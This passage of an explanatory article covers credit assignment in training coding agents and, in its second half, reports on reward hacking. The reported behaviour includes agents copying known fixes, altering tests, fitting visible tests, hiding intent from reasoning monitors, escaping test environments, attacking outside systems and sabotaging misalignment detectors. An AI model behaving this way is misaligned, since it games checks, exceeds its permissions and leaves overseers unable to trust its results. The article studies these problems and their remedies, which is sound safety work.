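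A bad result can also have different explanations. The agent may have had the information it needed and chosen badly, lacked information it had no way to get, or looked in a sensible place and found nothing. According to Zhang, most credit-assignment methods don't distinguish between these cases.

For larger requests, even the finished program is hard to judge. A description of a new program usually states what it should do and leaves the files and internal design open. *The Verification Horizon* estimates that covering every feature of such a project could easily take hundreds of tests. Each implementation also has its own corner cases, which tests written in advance can't anticipate.

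### Restoring more than the text

One way to measure a step's worth is to continue the task from that step. For a written solution, the software needs only the text so far. To continue a coding agent's run from turn 30, it also needs the files, running processes, database contents and installed packages as they were at that turn. If it restores only the text, the model will refer to edits that no longer exist. Some state, such as a web page on someone else's server, may be impossible to restore.

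Zhang recommends running supposedly identical branches several times to see how much their results differ. The amount of computation is another obstacle. Sampling nine continuations per turn, as in VinePPO, would take about as much computation over 64 turns as 290 full runs.

It would be much cheaper to infer credit from the logs of past runs, but Zhang proves that logs can leave even the sign of an action's effect undetermined. Suppose an agent sometimes restarts a database before running its tests. The database is in one of two hidden states, A or B, equally often. Because of something the logs leave out, the agent restarts it only in state A. Every run succeeds. Two different worlds fit these logs:

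| Hidden state | What the agent did | Logged result | Other choice, world 1 | Other choice, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Restarted | Success | Failure without a restart | Success without a restart |
| B | Didn't restart | Success | Success with a restart | Failure with a restart |

In world 1, always restarting would succeed every time and never restarting would succeed half the time, so a restart raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points. In world 2, it lowers the chance by 50 percentage points. More logs of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two worlds, because the missing results never occur in them. The software would have to restore the hidden state and try the other choice, or record the state from the start.

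Most methods for agents therefore estimate credit without restoring earlier states. Their scores can still improve training, even though they predict an action's effect rather than measure it.

### Learning a value for each turn

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, divided the problem between two levels. A critic learns the value of whole turns, and an ordinary policy gradient trains the tokens within each turn. The critic estimates the same $V(s)$ and $Q(s,a)$ as before, except that the action $a$ is now a whole response. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

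$$Q(s,a)\to r+\gamma V(s'),\qquad V(s)\to \text{the average of }Q(s,a)\text{ over the policy's responses}$$

Here $s'$ is the state after the environment replies, $r$ is any reward received in that turn, and $\gamma$ is a factor that can reduce the weight of later rewards. Information about the final result moves back one turn at a time, so in the average coding run it travels 64 steps instead of 131,000. On one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, a method that learned values token by token took more than ten days to converge.

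Every token in a turn then receives the same advantage, $Q(s,a)-V(s)$. If the critic estimates a 40% chance of success before a turn and 65% once the agent decides to reproduce the bug, that turn gets +0.25, even if the run later fails. A later edit to the wrong file might get −0.30. One version of ArCHer also adds a token-level baseline to reduce the noise.

ArCHer needed about a hundredth as many samples as methods such as PPO because its critic can learn from stored attempts. The experiments used models with up to 7 billion parameters.

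Xi and colleagues trained a process reward model for agents on two quantities, the chance of success after an action and the change in that chance since the previous action. If $M_t$ is the model's prediction after action $t$ and $\hat Q_t$ is the target, training minimizes

$$\tfrac12(M_t-\hat Q_t)^2+\beta\left[(M_t-M_{t-1})-(\hat Q_t-\hat Q_{t-1})\right]^2,$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. At the end of an attempt, the target is the actual result. Earlier targets combine later results with the model's own predictions, so nobody has to branch from the middle.

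Xi and colleagues compared this with Monte Carlo labels. Both kinds of reward model guided a search that kept the eight best partial attempts at each step:

| Task | Tokens sampled for Monte Carlo labels, relative to Xi's method | Score with Monte Carlo labels | Score with Xi's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 1.9 times | 70.5 | 76.0 |
| Grid world | 2.8 times | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| School-level mathematics | 1.5 times | 70.1 | 73.4 |

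The saving in computation should grow with the length of the task. The Monte Carlo labels came from 16 continuations from every step of one attempt, while Xi's method used 16 complete attempts. With the same set-up, Monte Carlo labels for a 64-turn run would take about 32 times as much computation as Xi's method. But the shopping task allowed at most 6 turns and the grid world 20, and none of the tasks involved programming.

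Learned values have done worse on real bugs. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenHands Critic, which had learned from coding runs in a similar way, by having it choose one of eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. With Qwen 3.6 27B, its choices solved 63.4% to 64.6% of the tasks, depending on how much of each run it read, while random choices solved 64.5%. With Nemotron 3 Ultra, its choices solved 57.8% to 60.4%, compared with 58.6% for random choices.

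Yao and colleagues argue that such critics are sensitive to changes in the policy and in the scaffold, the software that gives an agent its tools. A critic learns to recognize success from the behavior of one agent, but another agent may write shorter messages, run tests at a different point or recover from different mistakes.

### Judging an action once the result is known

When a run has succeeded, we can ask whether knowing about the success makes an action look more likely. If $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the policy's probability for the action and $h(a\mid s,\text{success})$ is the probability given that the run succeeded, Bayes' rule gives

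$$\rho=\frac{h(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}.$$

An action that raises the chance of success from 30% to 60% has a ratio of 2, and one that makes no difference has a ratio of 1. The ratio therefore gives the same information as comparing $Q$ and $V$.

The difficulty is finding $h$. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy itself to estimate it. Its method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and scores each action the model took by its probability under this new prompt. It then divides each score by the average for all actions in the run, multiplies this ratio by the reward, and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage as a turn-level term.

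That division departs from the formula, which divides by the action's own earlier probability. Suppose a run contains a routine command that scores 0.9 whether or not the model knows the outcome, and a clever search whose score rises from 0.3 to 0.6 once the model knows it. The true ratios are 1 and 2. HCAPO divides both later scores by their average, 0.75, and gets 1.2 for the command and 0.8 for the search. So it can reward an action for being predictable. And if failures earn a reward of 0, multiplying by the reward gives 0 for every turn of a failed run, so the hindsight score can't identify the turn that caused the failure.

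HCAPO still did well on short tasks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised success from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text. Spreading the credit over neighbouring turns raised the ALFWorld figure to 96.9%. These results show that the scores are useful for training, but not that each score is accurate. Zhang cautions that knowing the outcome doesn't separate an action's contribution from luck.

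*GraphHCA* (2026) points out that HCAPO needs an extra pass through the model to compute its scores. It also describes methods such as GiGPO, which compare different attempts that pass through the same state. These methods need no branching, but two coding agents rarely have exactly the same files and history after a few edits.

### Predicting the result of an unfinished run

A reward given before the end of a run would remove the need to finish it. Yao and colleagues had a judging model score unfinished runs on a checklist for the task, with items such as whether the agent had found the relevant code or checked for side effects after an edit. The score is a weighted average of the items.

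For training, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote each checklist after comparing earlier runs on the same task that had passed or failed the tests. The software then adjusted the weights to match the test results as closely as possible. During reinforcement learning, each new attempt stopped after 40 turns, and its advantage was its score minus the group's average. Yao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-weight model on SWE-bench Verified tasks and tested it on others:

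| Training | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 44.5% |
| Complete runs, rewarded by tests | 49.7% |
| The same, but updating only the first 40 turns | 49.8% |
| Runs stopped at 40 turns, rewarded by the checklist | 51.6% |

Training with the early reward used 52.7% fewer tokens, not counting the earlier runs needed to write the checklists. Part of the saving came from having fewer tied groups, which the software discarded. It discarded 34.3% of groups when tests supplied the reward and 9.9% when the checklist did. The 1.9-point lead is less certain, because the reported uncertainty doesn't cover differences between training runs and each run had only 250 training tasks.

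The checklist's ranking of two attempts agreed with the tests 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Its predictions are therefore weak, and the experiment supports using them as an easy-to-compute training signal more than as a way to tell whether a particular run will succeed. All 40 turns also share the same score, so credit assignment among them is no finer than before.

The third row of the table better shows where credit matters. Ignoring everything after turn 40 did not make results worse, although complete runs averaged about 60 turns. Yao and colleagues found that the policy's choices were less certain in the early turns, and that agents rarely gave up a wrong idea about a bug's cause.

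Early scores can also be used to decide which attempts to continue. With Nemotron, this method solved 67.6% of tasks, compared with 63.4% for the best method that judged finished runs and 76.2% for a perfect choice among eight attempts. Here, the judging model was given lessons from earlier runs on other tasks. Lessons from Qwen's runs raised Nemotron's results by 1 or 2 points, but lessons from Nemotron's runs lowered Qwen's by 5 to 7 points. Checklists therefore also depend on the policy, although they don't require retraining a critic.

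### A test for each stage

Developers can also divide a long task into stages and test the code after each one. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark of 69 such tasks, each with 5 to 15 stages. In one task, the agent writes a Lua interpreter in Java for version 5.1 of the language, then upgrades its own code one version at a time to 5.5. Each stage has hidden tests and a time limit of two to four hours, and most stages also retest behaviour from earlier ones.

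The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the stages but completed 18.5% of its attempts at whole tasks. A single reward at the end would be 0 for all the incomplete attempts, including those that passed most of their stages. Stage results would distinguish those attempts from ones that passed few stages and would narrow down where a fault occurred, although a typical later stage takes 45 minutes of work.

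A failure at one stage can result from a decision made at an earlier one. Lua 5.1 has a single number type, while Lua 5.3 introduces a separate integer type. An interpreter that stores every number as a floating-point value can pass the first stage, Lua 5.1, and then be hard to adapt to 5.3. If it fails the 5.3 tests for this reason, the decision that caused the failure was made two stages earlier, when it was reasonable for the language as it stood.

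Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of stages that followed a passed stage and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Faults carried over from the earlier stage could explain the gap, but so could the difficulty of the task, since a model that struggles with one part of a database will probably struggle with the next. Separating the two explanations would require starting each stage from a correct solution to the earlier ones, a comparison that Zeng and colleagues leave to future work.

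The agent's own report can't replace the test. Stages that agents reported complete without naming any problem still failed 57% of the time, not much less than the 65% for all stages.

Good stages take a lot of work to make. Every stage in the benchmark has a reference solution, and experienced engineers reviewed each task twice. The tasks follow published language versions, software releases and upgrade guides, which provide natural stages. Ordinary requests to an agent rarely come with such stages.

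### Judging a web page by using it

When tests are not enough, developers can have a model judge the result. The Qwen team's judge for web pages, described in *The Verification Horizon*, checks about 26 items per task, covering functions, content, appearance, layout and ease of use. Its ranking of eight models correlated well with people's ranking (0.81 to 0.91). But when comparing two individual pages, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Ties may explain some of the disagreement, but it is still a concern for GRPO, which depends on comparing individual attempts.

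A judge given only code and screenshots can't tell whether a menu opens, so the team built one that uses the page. A model reads the page's structure and writes a complete list of clicks, scrolls and key presses. A program carries them out in a real browser and records what happens, and a judging model scores the recording and the code against the checklist. Choosing each click after seeing the result of the previous one would take more computation and let mistakes build up. Presumably, though, a fixed plan can't respond to an unexpected dialog box.

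Policies trained with reinforcement learning against the static judges raised their scores by writing longer and longer code. With the browser judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The team also used the browser judge to choose training examples, picking the best of four pages each time, which raised an intermediate model's score in human evaluation from 78 to 84.

### Learning from users' replies

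People who use a coding assistant often reveal whether it did what they wanted, for example by writing "no, revert it", rephrasing the request or moving on to the next task. *The Verification Horizon* used a model to label 535,737 exchanges between a company's senior engineers and their assistant. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of users' replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

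These labels assign credit to everything the agent did in answer to one request, which is finer than one score for the whole conversation. But a rejected answer can contain many sensible searches and edits. The team saw signs of this when it trained a model to imitate the conversations and varied the weight on rejected answers:

| Weight on rejected answers | Average score on three SWE-bench benchmarks |
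|---|---|
| 1 (same as the rest) | 41.8% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0 | 37.2% |

Leaving out rejected answers made the model worse, and the Qwen team concludes that these answers still contain much worth learning. The uneven pattern suggests that some of the variation is noise.

Another method, Span-KTO, trains the model to make approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely than they are under a fixed copy of the model, and to imitate neutral ones. It raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% with plain imitation to 59.8%, and on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. These gains may seem to conflict with the table, since Span-KTO discourages rejected answers. One possible explanation is that it discourages an answer less once the answer is unlikely enough, which limits the damage to the sound steps inside it.

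### An agent that inspects the finished project

When an agent writes a whole project from a description, the Qwen team uses a second agent to evaluate it. The evaluator turns the description into a checklist, inspects and runs the code, writes its own tests and gives an overall score. *The Verification Horizon* checks these scores on 104 tasks that have test suites, with up to four solutions to each.

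Early versions of the evaluator often read the code without running it. After the team added instructions to run tests, the evaluator checked single functions and missed projects that failed to start. Sometimes it repaired the code before scoring it, or dismissed a failed test as unimportant. Better instructions raised the share of tasks on which it picked the best solution from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a still more detailed version lowered it to 59.6%. With the final instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 did best of four models, at 70.4%.

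Picking the best of four projects is easier than recognizing whether a single project is good. Solutions that Opus scored 8 or higher, the intended passing score, averaged only 0.615 on the original tests. In reinforcement learning, an evaluator that correctly finds faults in every project and gives them all the same low score would produce no gradient.

The team has reported results from using the evaluator to select examples for imitation:

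| Training examples | Number | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.4 |
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.6 |
| Selected by the evaluator | 9,139 | 23.5 |
| All available | 19,050 | 24.8 |

Selecting training examples added 1.9 points when the training sets were the same size, but training on all the examples did better and took more compute. Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model's work, regardless of which examples the team chose. The evaluator also gives each project a single score, and the Qwen team says that how to divide that score among the many decisions behind a project is an open problem.

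## What do coding agents learn when their tests can be gamed?

A coding agent sometimes has internet access, and the tests usually run only on the final state of the project. If the agent copies the developers' published fix, the final code looks the same as if it had found the bug itself, so the test results are the same in both cases.

An agent can find the answer instead of working it out, for example in a later version of the project. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination, because an engineer fixing a new bug would have no later fix to look up. An agent can also alter the tests or the software that runs them, or write code that handles only the test cases it can see. Copying a correct fix is like counting 9 as a prime in a math problem and still getting the correct answer, 77. The result is correctly marked as right, but training credits the wrong steps. When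 an agent alters the tests, the result may also be marked incorrectly.

### How training reinforces a shortcut

Suppose GRPO samples eight attempts at a hard bug. In seven of them the agent works honestly and fails, and in the eighth it looks up the fix and passes. Every token of the eighth attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and every token of the others gets −0.38. Training makes looking up the fix more likely, along with everything else the agent did in that attempt, such as reading the bug report, and it discourages the honest work in the other seven. On an easy bug all eight attempts would pass, and the shortcut would earn nothing extra. The pressure to cheat therefore comes mostly from tasks that the policy seldom solves honestly.

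Broken tasks are worse, because honest attempts rarely earn any reward. If the tests require a function name that the instruction doesn't mention, an honest attempt almost never passes, so nearly all the positive advantages go to shortcuts. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that training environments that are vulnerable to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

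### The Qwen team's monitoring experiment

*The Verification Horizon* has the most detailed public figures on shortcuts during training. Before training, the Qwen team removed later changes from each project's history, because they could reveal the fix, and turned off network access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then searched the agents' logs for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour:

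| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Attempts with it that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing the patch with the evaluator in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the software that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving material that contains the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
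| Altering what the tests expect | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| All attempts | | 60.0% |

Only the two behaviours that involve looking for a solution were associated with above-average success. The Qwen team takes this as a sign that cleaning up the environments had removed much of the benefit of the other five. Difficulty could also explain part of the pattern, since an agent stuck on a hard bug is more likely to try a shortcut and more likely to fail. Attempts that use a behaviour with a low overall pass rate could still score higher than the honest attempts in their GRPO group.

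Because the team couldn't foresee every shortcut, it added a monitor during reinforcement learning. The monitor records each attempt's commands, network requests, opened files and edits, and compares them with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request. A match triggers a token-level penalty. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of attempts, mainly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and recurring new tricks go on the list. Unlike the test result, the log can show which command took the shortcut, which is useful for credit assignment.

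The team then tested models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. In the table, a "clean" pass is one that didn't trigger the monitor, and the last column adds the clean and hacked passes together:

| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with monitor | Hacked passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
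| Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that cheated. In the run without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high while clean passes fell sharply late in training. The paper's introduction credits the improvement to the monitor and the task filter described earlier, but this comparison is between training with and without the monitor.

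Most of the 20-point rise in clean passes comes from the monitored model making a larger share of honest attempts, and it may not have been better at fixing bugs. Among attempts that didn't trigger the monitor, about 65% passed for the model trained without it and 61% for the model trained with it. This comparison is rough, because the unmonitored model may have taken shortcuts mainly on hard bugs, leaving the easier ones among its honest attempts.

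The same monitor set the penalties and classified passes as clean, so a trick missing from its list would count as honest work, and training would reinforce it. The regular updates reduce this risk, but a separate check of the final model's clean passes would be better evidence that the cheating had stopped.

### How often do current models cheat?

The answer depends heavily on the test. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR uses these tasks to estimate a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a person would take) that a model completes half the time. The estimate changed enormously with the treatment of cheating:

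| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. Three weeks later, Compagna (2026), in *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol*, reported no confirmed cheating by the same model on a security company's set of real coding tasks. Both results can be right because, as METR points out, the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats.

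Public benchmarks are unusually easy for agents to game because the answers are often online. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a review by the coding company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. A judging model classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieving a known fix.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, therefore tested models on unseen problems in an environment that couldn't leak the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find them. The agents searched the project's history, then its underlying storage, and then the rest of the file system for newer code or hidden tests. These attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, as the GRPO example would lead us to expect. Gui argues that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but tests on finished models can't establish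 it, since a model could also search just because it is stuck.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, covers a wider range of work. Its score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using. Deleting the file broke the intent of the task, but it is quite different from copying a bug fix.

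| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The Claude and Grok figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story. Such large differences on the same scenarios suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But the best models may not behave as well on harder work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

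Stronger models don't consistently cheat more. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally did, except for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other, and a third that found the opposite.

A low rate could also mean that a model has become better at hiding its cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might be more concerned, since the model could have learned to evade detection. Gray Swan's results don't show which explanation applies to GPT-6.2.

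### From cheating on tests to other behaviour

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may also start to misbehave elsewhere. In a November 2025 study, Anthropic trained a model on real coding tasks that it could cheat on. Rogero reports that learning to cheat sharply increased the model's deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. According to The Decoder, when researchers asked the model to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human preferences made the model behave well in chats, but it remained misaligned when programming.

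Attempts to repeat this outside Anthropic have had less consistent results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reproduced part of the effect at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), using competitive programming problems that models could cheat on in three ways. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat without becoming severely misaligned in other ways. Nobody had told these models that the cheats existed, and their training tasks were more varied than AISI's, though probably less realistic than Anthropic's. Any of these differences could matter, so the studies don't show why learning to cheat sometimes leads to wider misalignment.

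In August 2026, Anthropic trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. The model became strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to take harmful actions to do so. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building biological weapons. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't behave this badly in the cybersecurity simulations.

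This is stronger evidence than a survey of finished models, because the comparison includes the same model before and after training. But Anthropic chose only flawed environments, whereas an ordinary training run mixes them with many sound ones. Another language model simulated the results of the agent's actions, so the experiment shows what the agent would attempt but not what it could achieve.

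OpenAI calls this kind of behaviour reward-seeking, meaning a model forms an idea of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Rogero cites a test of OpenAI's o3 in which people's instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader.

A serious case has also occurred outside a simulation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find the answers to their test. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models had been exploiting an internal software system for over two months before the company noticed. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models found another way to use the system. Training may have strengthened these habits, but the sequence of events alone doesn't show how much.

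Cheating can spread between agents without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When an agent saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it cheated 94% of the time. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. If cheating spread this way during training, one agent's shortcut could appear in several attempts, and the reward would then reinforce it in all of them.

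### Sealing the environment

The most direct remedy is to remove the opportunity to cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environments cut the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points (87.7%), which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models solved as many tasks as before. Sealing the environment also improves the training signal, because a model gets no extra reward for searching for a hidden answer it can't find.

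However, developers have to block every way to cheat, and agents keep looking for new ones. Rogero describes earlier work by the Qwen team in which agents tried other commands when certain GitHub actions were blocked. The scale of training also makes careful checking hard. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments in its main training mix for problems such as possible cheats and broken tasks, and readmitted them only after repairs. Even afterwards, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

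### Watching what the agent does

A monitor can catch shortcuts that an environment's designers missed. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared several ways of detecting them and found that a judging model was highly effective in clear cases, while extra hidden tests added little, probably because they also check only the final code. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a judge by planting opportunities to cheat and automatically detecting when a model uses them. This is useful for comparing models, but it misses cheating that doesn't use a planted opportunity.

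Asking the agent whether it cheated is less reliable. UK AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules.

The model's written reasoning often reveals cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit justification. But if training penalizes the reasoning, the model can learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating, as happened in an OpenAI experiment that Rogero cites. Anthropic tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning for this reason, though it discovered in 2026 that some runs had done so by accident. The Qwen monitor is less exposed to this problem because it looks at commands and files, and an agent that leaves its plan out of its reasoning still has to open the page that contains the fix.

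Monitoring can also show when to undo training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also earning rewards for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier, changed the environments and resumed training. The longer a habit builds up before developers notice it, the more training they lose by going back.

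### Telling the model that shortcuts are allowed

Telling models not to cheat has had mixed results. Rogero reproduces figures from a 2025 METR test in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only the methods that the task's designer intended. With two other requests, the rate was 70%.

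Telling a model not to cheat can backfire during training. If the model cheats anyway and gets rewarded, training reinforces disobeying the instruction as well as cheating. The Decoder reports that strict prompts against cheating made the model in Anthropic's November 2025 study more likely to sabotage and lie.

Inoculation prompting instead tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The reward still reinforces the shortcut, but a model that takes it is now following instructions. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives five versions of this prompt, ranging from one that asks the model to cheat in order to expose weak environments to one that warns that only "dangerously misaligned AIs" would cheat. In Anthropic's study, permission to cheat almost eliminated the blatant misalignment, and the company already uses the method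 to train Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*.

The permission seems to work best in the prompt itself. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) instead trained models beforehand on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The models then practised on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so they could pass only by cheating. The documents didn't protect them from wider misalignment.

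Researchers don't fully understand why inoculation works, and Rogero cites evidence that misalignment can remain hidden until a particular context brings it out. Giving a model permission to game its tests also doesn't correct the reward. A policy that can pass by copying a fix still earns the same reward for copying as for finding the bug, so training does less to teach it to program, even if it stays harmless in other ways.
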